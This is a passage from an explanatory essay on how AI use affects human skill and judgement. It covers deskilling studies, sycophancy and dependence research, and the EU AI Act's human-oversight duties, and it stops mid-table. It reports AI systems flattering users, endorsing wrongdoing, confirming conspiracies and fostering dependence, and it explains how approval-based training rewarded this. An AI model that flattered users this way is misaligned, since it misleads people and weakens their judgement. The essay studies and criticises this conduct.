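More reading time helps a company only if its reviewers can tell sound work from faulty work. Bainbridge feared that people who only monitor a machine would lose this ability, and researchers have since looked for signs of that loss in doctors, programmers and students who use AI. Their studies concern three different effects that people often confuse.

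| Effect | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A doctor who used to find growths can no longer find them | Measure the same people's unaided work before they get the tool and after they give it up |
| Never acquiring a skill | A student does well on homework with a chatbot and fails the exam | Let some learners use the tool and others not, then test everyone without it |
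| Doing worse only while the tool is in use | A doctor looks less carefully in the months when a tool often looks for her | Measure unaided work during those months, and again once the tool has gone |

Someone who has lost a skill needs retraining, and someone who never had it needs to learn it, but a lapse in attention may end without training once the person stops using the tool.

### Doctors who search for growths

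In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool only marks suspected growths on the video screen and is not generative. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

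In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

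The study was observational, so something other than the tool may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients from the waiting list. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

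The examinations with AI strengthen this doubt. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. The difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if heavier workloads or different patients had lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become less careful on days without AI, and that trials comparing days with and without AI may therefore exaggerate its benefit.

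Even if the tool did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, they were unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. More plausibly, they searched less carefully because they had become used to the tool's help. The researchers suggest that doctors become less motivated and focused without the tool, and cite an experiment in which doctors detected less on breast scans when they expected AI support.

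*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether using AI causes a lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

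| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work.

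But the trial can't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%. The tool also made no measurable difference to their detection while they had it, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. People who don't rely on a tool are unlikely to lose a skill because of it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

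Some evidence suggests that AI can improve beginners' skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though their study was retrospective and included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

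### Programmers who learn something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people acquire a skill in the first place when they use AI. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, was told to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI.

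The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the quiz. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors). This fits what happened during the tasks, where the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and the typical AI user into one, so AI users had less practice in resolving them.

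AI users took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But every AI user finished the second task, while four of the 26 others ran out of time. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster. The researchers then gave both groups hints on ordinary Python syntax, which may have reduced the advantage, so the experiment is better evidence about learning than about speed.

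The averages also hide large differences between AI users. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
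| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by handing over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three rows averaged 33%. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

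The table doesn't prove that asking about concepts protects learning, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood this kind of programming may have asked better questions and also scored higher. Some of the groups are also tiny. The experiment lasted about an hour, participants received a flat $150, and their jobs didn't depend on knowing Trio. The AI users learned less in that hour, but they might have caught up after a month of real work. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people even less to do.

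### Students with a chatbot and with a tutor

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) covered much more material in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The maths sessions they studied made up about 15% of the curriculum in three grades. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot, and another with GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of direct answers. A third group used only traditional resources such as the textbook.

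Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper, reports that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17% worse than students who had never had the AI. The tutor's safeguards removed most of this harm. Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to students using the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

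PsyPost adds that students copied flawed answers from the plain chatbot without understanding them and misjudged how much they had learned. A better model would give fewer wrong answers, but a student who copies a correct answer still hasn't solved the problem. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would also have misjudged who was learning.

This experiment, like the one with programmers, is about never acquiring a skill rather than losing one, because the students had not mastered the material beforehand. It covers one subject at one school and doesn't show whether the students caught up later. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a longer-term study, a 2026 analysis of ten years of data from 3.2 million interactions with software that adapts exercises to each student. Study time on problems that AI can easily answer fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, and students later did worse on supervised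 tests of what they remembered. Unlike in the experiments, nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes in how they studied may have contributed.

### The essay writers' brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most famous study in this area and also one of the weakest. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. After three sessions, 18 people returned for a fourth, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The researchers reported that the former ChatGPT users did not fully recover, and called the effect "cognitive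 debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that such a design needs about 159 participants. They also found that the preprint gives contradictory accounts of the fourth session's quoting results. It also doesn't clearly explain how the researchers corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests, enough for chance alone to produce some positive results.

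They also question what the measurements mean. Weaker connectivity can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. People may fail to quote a sentence because ChatGPT wrote it, not because they have become worse at remembering their own writing. The first three sessions are therefore evidence of what people do while using the tool. Only the fourth could show a lasting effect, and its 18 participants wrote on topics they had already seen.

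### From a missing skill to a loss of control

Mitchell and colleagues put the case for a link between skill and control in four words: "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has three premises:

1. People need the skill to oversee the work.
2. Using AI erodes the skill.
3. Nothing else can replace it.

If all three hold, people who rely on AI for long enough will be unable to control it.

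The less skilled programmers missed more silent defects, which shows that people need skill to oversee work, but they may not need every skill. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact command syntax will matter less as AI tools spread, while understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors will still matter. A reviewer who has forgotten how to write a command can still notice that a program ignores refunds.

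The claim that using AI erodes skill combines two effects. Learners may fail to develop a skill, and people who already have it may lose it. The experiments with programmers and students support the first effect, mainly for those who let the AI do the thinking. The evidence on the second is one Polish study, whose result has several other possible explanations, and a Norwegian trial that found no loss. Mitchell and colleagues mention both effects, which would cause trouble at different times. A company with experienced reviewers may notice nothing for years and then find that it has trained no successors, especially if it has also cut junior hiring.

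Automated checks, backups and limits on agents can partly replace the skill. A company doesn't need every employee to keep it, as long as some do and have time to use it. But somebody has to decide what to test and which limits to set, and some errors leave no trace that a test could find. If a doctor and a detection tool both miss an adenoma, for example, nobody may know until the patient falls ill years later.

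So the argument holds for work in which only a skilled person can notice an error and nobody is keeping up that skill. This is a much narrower claim than saying that AI use in general leads to a loss of control, but it covers some of the work where errors do the most damage.

### Whether people will adapt

A common reply is that people have always let tools take over skills and turned to other things. Few adults can do long division quickly, and calculators have made this harmless. With search engines, people no longer need to memorise facts they can look up. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make the medical version of this argument in a letter about the Polish study. They call the change "skill reallocation" and suggest that a doctor who has help spotting growths can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth.

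If reallocation had happened in Poland, something else should have improved. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), and their overall detection was no better with AI than it had been without it. Van de Sande and colleagues write that the study shows reallocation already happening, but it found only an apparent decline in one skill and didn't measure how well doctors exposed the bowel wall or chose treatments. In a reply printed beside the letter, Budzyń and his colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating.

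Kosmyna's experiment, the only study here that included search engines, weakens the comparison between them and chatbots. People who used a search engine quoted from their essays as well as people who had no help, while ChatGPT users did worse. Stanković and colleagues use this result to argue against the idea that handing over more of a task always builds up more debt. It also suggests that chatbots differ from search engines in an important way, since someone who uses a search engine still has to write the essay. The study was small, so this is only weak evidence.

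Calculators are a better comparison, but they work as an example because they hardly ever get a sum wrong. Someone who has forgotten long division doesn't need it to check the calculator. AI systems do make mistakes, which is why people supervise them, and a supervisor may need the very skill that the system has taken over. People can safely give up a skill only once the tool no longer needs a supervisor who has it. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this, and consider reallocation unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need if the AI fails or misleads them.

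Adaptation also depends on people noticing what they can no longer do, but the students who used the plain chatbot misjudged how much they had learned.

### Remedies for missing practice

The best evidence is for tools that hold back the answer. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm in the Turkish school. Its students had far better practice scores than the others but apparently learned no more than students without AI. Because the tutor combined hints with teachers' input, the experiment can't show which of them protected learning. A company that wants the same protection for its new staff should therefore expect to put some of its experts' time into the tool. ChatGPT and Claude Code also offer learning modes, which Shen and Tamkin mention but did not test.

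Asking an ordinary assistant only about concepts adds no expense, and the seven programmers who did this finished in about the same time as the rest of their group. None of the studies described here randomly assigned people to use AI this way, though, so the habit is promising but unproven.

Doctors more often recommend unaided practice. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. Doctors at the Polish centres were, in effect, already doing this, as they carried out nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction. If the tool caused the fall in detection, switching it off on some days didn't prevent that fall. The Norwegian doctors worked without the tool for a whole phase of the trial, and their detection was about the same as at the start. Longer breaks may restore attention, or these doctors may never have lost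 it. Neither study compared doctors who had planned practice and feedback with doctors who had none.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, which would reveal a decline hidden by good results with AI. A single doctor does too few examinations for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period, and the Polish doctors averaged 42 each before the tool arrived and 34 after. Hospitals would have to pool many doctors' results or track them for longer than three months.

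## Chat assistants that flatter or foster dependence

An AI system can weaken people's judgement even when it does none of their work for them. Someone who discusses a quarrel or a business plan with a chat assistant still makes the decision, but an assistant that praises whatever they propose doesn't help them make it. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

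### How user approval produced flattery

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

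The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models. After a model has learned from a large amount of text and from examples of good answers, it writes replies to many prompts, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. These signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

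A small example shows how a change of weights can have this effect. Suppose a user wants to leave her job without having found another, and the model could either point out the risks or praise her courage. With invented scores out of 10, the two replies compare like this:

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts 10% | Total if approval counts 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
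| Praises her courage | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The flattering reply scores higher overall once approval counts for more than a third of the total, even though nobody has told the model to flatter and the main signal still rates the other reply higher. OpenAI didn't publish the actual weights it gave each signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. Those ratings still have some value, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

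### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it with standard questions, safety checks, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial among a small number of users. The new version did well on the standard questions, and the trial was encouraging because users liked it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety checks that could stop a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

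That trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. The new signal had trained the model to win much the same kind of approval, so the model would tend to do well in the trial.

Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

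OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the user trial looks good. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even small updates. In its first statement, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it works only if people eventually find out that they got bad advice. For example, someone who ended a friendship because an assistant took her side may still be satisfied a year later.

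### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o, which many users liked. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. Others had practical concerns, and OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

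OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, but developers could still use it in their own software. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, though that is still a lot of people on a service this large. The figure probably understates the model's popularity, because only paying subscribers had got it back. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of those users could not have chosen GPT-4o.

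The protest shows that people valued the model, but not that it had harmed them. People also complain when a company discontinues a word processor they have used for years. To find out whether an assistant makes people dependent, researchers have to follow its users over time.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Shortly before the April update, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they chose. They defined emotional dependence as feeling that one needed the chatbot and being distressed without it.

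People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it, and someone whose friends moved away during the four weeks might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the study, and so did time spent with other people. Because the study had no group without a chatbot, these changes could also have come from the season or the holidays.

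The assigned conditions are better evidence. For the same amount of use, people with either voice finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These advantages shrank as use increased, and people with the expressive voice used the assistant for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Participants assigned to discuss personal subjects ended up a little lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own subjects. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. A company that looks for dependence only in emotional conversations could therefore miss people who depend on the assistant for other things.

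Most participants did little more than the study required. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot. Those heavy users may account for much of the problem. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. Average scores can therefore look reassuring even if those few people are doing badly.

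### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy may affect many more people than emotional dependence does, because a chat assistant can flatter anyone who asks it for advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general questions about personal problems, human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. The models' rate was on average 48% higher, which apparently means percentage points. The typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 questions, so the comparison leaves out most of its answers.

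The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would have. This shows that the models were poor at recognising when a user had behaved badly. To show that they favour users, one would also need to know how often they blame people whom the forum cleared. The comparison with human advisers is better evidence of flattery.

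All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. They include a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew. Cheng and colleagues took the flattering replies for their experiments from this older version, which had defended posters whom the forum condemned. OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o therefore removed the worst of the flattery but not the model's tendency to flatter.

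The experiments tested what such replies do to people. About 1,600 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. Another 800 described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight rounds of conversation. These are the differences between people who received agreement and people who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7:

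| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varied tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with varied claims about who wrote the reply | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. A warmer tone did not change how much a reply influenced participants. Labelling the reply as written by an AI system also made no difference, although participants trusted it less when they believed a machine had written it.

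They still preferred the agreeable version. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many also described it as objective or fair, about as often as people who had talked to the critical version described that one, so they hadn't noticed the flattery and couldn't correct for it.

An important weakness of the live experiment is that neither chatbot judged the user's case on its merits, and there was no neutral version for comparison. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The experiment shows that a chatbot can shift people's view of a quarrel by about one point on a seven-point scale, but not how much of the shift came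 from flattery and how much from undeserved blame. The imagined conflicts are clearer on this point, because the forum had already found the person at fault, so the agreeable reply misled the reader. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers measured mainly participants' intentions, not whether they later made up with anyone.

### Distorted judgement in real conversations

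*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such things happen outside experiments, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations, rated the risk that each would distort someone's judgement, and looked for signs that it had, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

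| What became distorted | Example | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that colleagues are spying on the user | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user lets Claude decide who is a good person | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user sends a break-up message that Claude wrote | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

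Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day, the number Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, would have about 76,000 that carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Risk also varied by subject, with moderate or severe risk of any kind appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those on software development.

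Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by confirming what they already suspected than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. Users then came back with larger claims. In some conversations, Claude called ordinary technical glitches proof of a conspiracy. Other users asked it what to write to a partner, sent the message word for word and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

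The rates are rough estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 did the detailed classification, and in over 95% of test cases its rating was within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always chose "mild" would also be within one level of every rating except "severe". The count of distortions that actually happened is probably too low, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and couldn't see what a user did afterwards unless she mentioned it in the same chat.

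Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that the user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. But it was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, probably because they still believed it.

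A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time, and it can reflect only the harm that the user has noticed by then. What people approve of in the moment can differ from what they would endorse on reflection, with more information and the consequences in view. Wherever the two differ, training on approval moves the model towards the first. This explains why OpenAI's update pleased the people in its trial, and why participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. (Approvals that tired reviewers give to an AI agent are an unreliable training signal for a similar reason.)

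A user's disapproval can be just as misleading as approval. Users may reject a correct answer because it is unwelcome, and a supportive answer may deserve approval because the user was in the right. So developers can't fix sycophancy by rewarding disagreement. They need evidence of an answer's quality that doesn't come from the user's immediate reaction.

### A manager who tests a plan

Suppose a manager wants to close her company's telephone line and send all customers to online chat. She describes the plan to an AI assistant, says she is excited about it and asks for feedback. The assistant calls the plan bold and well reasoned, adds two minor suggestions and offers to write the announcement. She then tells her director that she has tested the plan.

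How much a manager learns when an assistant approves her plan depends on how often it approves bad plans. Suppose half of all plans like hers are good, and the assistant approves 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones. Out of 200 plans, it approves 95 good and 85 bad, so an approved plan has a 53% chance of being good, barely more than the 50% chance it had before she asked. If the assistant approved 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, its approval would raise the chance to 75%.

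The harm comes from the difference between 53% and what she now believes. If she hadn't asked the assistant, she might have shown the plan to a colleague who answers the phone and knows that many callers can't use the chat. After the assistant's praise, she may see no need to. The usual measure of appropriate reliance would also miss this failure, because it depends on disagreements, and a sycophantic assistant rarely disagrees.

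The experiments on flattery concerned personal conflicts, so the size of the effect on business plans is unknown. The manager has some advantages over someone in a quarrel, since she can look up how many customers call and what they ask about. But she also has a stake in the plan and has told the assistant which answer she hopes for.

### The companies' rules and how well they work

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules on reliance, engagement and users' relationships with other people. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic's are in Claude's constitution. Developers often use such documents to generate artificial examples for training, as Sharma and colleagues note, but human feedback is still an important part of the process.

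The April update shows that a rule achieves little if nobody tests whether the model follows it. OpenAI wrote a week after the release that its Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy, but no release test covered this rule.

The two companies' publications also suggest different ideas of what protects a user. OpenAI stressed user control. It said that one default personality can't suit everyone, and promised to let users choose among several and adjust behaviour they disliked, as far as this was safe. Sharma and colleagues judge a conversation by whether the user ends up with accurate beliefs and acts on her own values. They argue that people have to discover those values for themselves, and that even a well-meaning assistant can do harm by substituting its own. These standards can conflict when, for example, a user chooses a flattering personality that leaves her with a false picture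 of her marriage.

OpenAI has also added reminders to take a break. They make sense if long use causes loneliness and dependence, but the four-week study couldn't show that it does. If lonely people simply use the chatbot more, a reminder will interrupt them without making them less lonely. A company could test whether the reminders help by showing them to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups a few months later.

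Little of the evidence on whether the models behave as the companies want is independent. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a bad reply, such as a request to confirm a dubious belief, and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its choices included about as many answers that encouraged distorted judgement as a random selection would have, so the general aims it was trained on neither worsened nor reduced the problem. The test doesn't show how often the finished assistant breaks a rule, because the prompts were artificial and the researchers tested only the preference model.

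Fang and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can vary between its text and voice versions. According to an automated classifier, the text version of ChatGPT reminded people of the value of human contact in about 23% of its messages, more often than either voice version. It ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in about 3% of messages, compared with 14% for the expressive voice version. A company that tests only typed conversations could miss these differences. OpenAI staff took part in the study, so it isn't an independent check.

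Cheng and colleagues, who work at universities, provide the most independent test. Between March and August 2025, they examined models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and found that on average the models endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. This finding is relevant to the rule against sycophancy, but the study didn't test whether an assistant encourages dependence or supports a user's friendships. To test that, outside researchers would need to follow conversations over weeks, which is difficult without the companies' data.

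### Whether such rules are paternalistic

Some users will object that none of this is the company's business. Adults may spend their evenings as they like, and the subscribers who asked for GPT-4o knew its manner and preferred it. A company that replaces what they ask for with what it thinks they should want treats them like children. It is also a poor judge of their lives, because it knows only what they type. Sharma and colleagues concede that the high approval ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer to others, and not only a weakness of short-term feedback.

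A company can't avoid deciding how its assistant behaves, because a model has no natural manner before training. When OpenAI gave more weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it made a choice on users' behalf without announcing it. People who ask for advice usually want to know whether they are right. The participants who called a flattering chatbot objective hadn't chosen flattery, because they thought they were getting an honest opinion. A rule against hidden flattery respects such people's choice by giving them what they asked for.

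This reply doesn't apply to people who knowingly choose encouragement or comfort. A novelist may want only encouragement for her first draft, and a grieving man may want comfort tonight and advice next week. If they say so, an assistant that insists on criticism only annoys them. The assistant can leave out the criticism without claiming that the draft is brilliant.

Reliance is also often harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who use satellite navigation and can no longer find their way by the stars. They don't count this as a loss of power, because people don't need that skill to see their situation accurately or act on their values. By the same reasoning, a man who has an assistant write all his complaints to the gas company doesn't need to be told to practise his writing, though he might reasonably prefer to write letters to his daughter himself.

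The case for overriding a user's wishes is strongest in an emergency. Sharma and colleagues put immediate safety ahead of independence when someone is suicidal or in danger from a violent partner. The case is much weaker for a lonely person who is in no danger and enjoys talking to a chatbot. A company that tells her to see her friends more often is assuming that the chatbot keeps her from them, which the four-week study doesn't establish. If she is housebound or has no friends nearby, the advice only reminds her of the company she lacks.

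## The EU's legal requirement of human oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules for their chat assistants themselves and can change them. For some other AI systems, the European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. Its AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, requires companies that develop "high-risk" systems (providers) to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems (deployers) must appoint suitable people to oversee them.

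### Which systems the duty covers, and from when

Some high-risk systems are part of products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. Others serve purposes on a list that includes education, employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples from recruitment. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt, as is one that checks whether a lawyer belongs to the bar. A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because they base their decisions largely on the ranking. Employers therefore can't avoid the rules simply by adding a human in the loop, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* points out in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines.

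Most everyday office and coding uses fall outside the duty. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that general AI tools for tasks such as drafting job adverts and annual reviews are usually not high-risk, but warns that the line isn't always clear. Ordinary customer service and programming aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to Klarna's assistant or Replit's agent. But the same language model can draft adverts in one product and rank applicants in another. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a company that builds a ranking tool on another company's model is responsible for making the tool comply.

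The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

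### What providers and deployers must do

Under Article 14, a provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. They must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Article 14* then lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It specifies how many people are needed only for remote biometric identification, where two must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for police and border control.

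Article 26 gives deployers their own duties. Its original wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk, as defined in the Act, even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

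### A recruiter with 200 applications a day

Suppose a recruiter must handle 200 applications a day. A tool built on a language model gives each applicant a score and a short explanation, and she decides whom to invite for an interview. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 2 minutes and 24 seconds per application. Her manager judges her by how quickly she fills vacancies. The table compares the five abilities in Article 14 with her working conditions.

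| What she must be able to do | On paper | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | She has a manual and has taken a course | She sees single applications, so she can't notice a bias that appears only across hundreds |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning appears above the ranking | She remembers the warning but has no time to act on it |
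| Interpret the output correctly | Each score comes with an explanation | She can't tell whether the explanation gives the real reason for the score |
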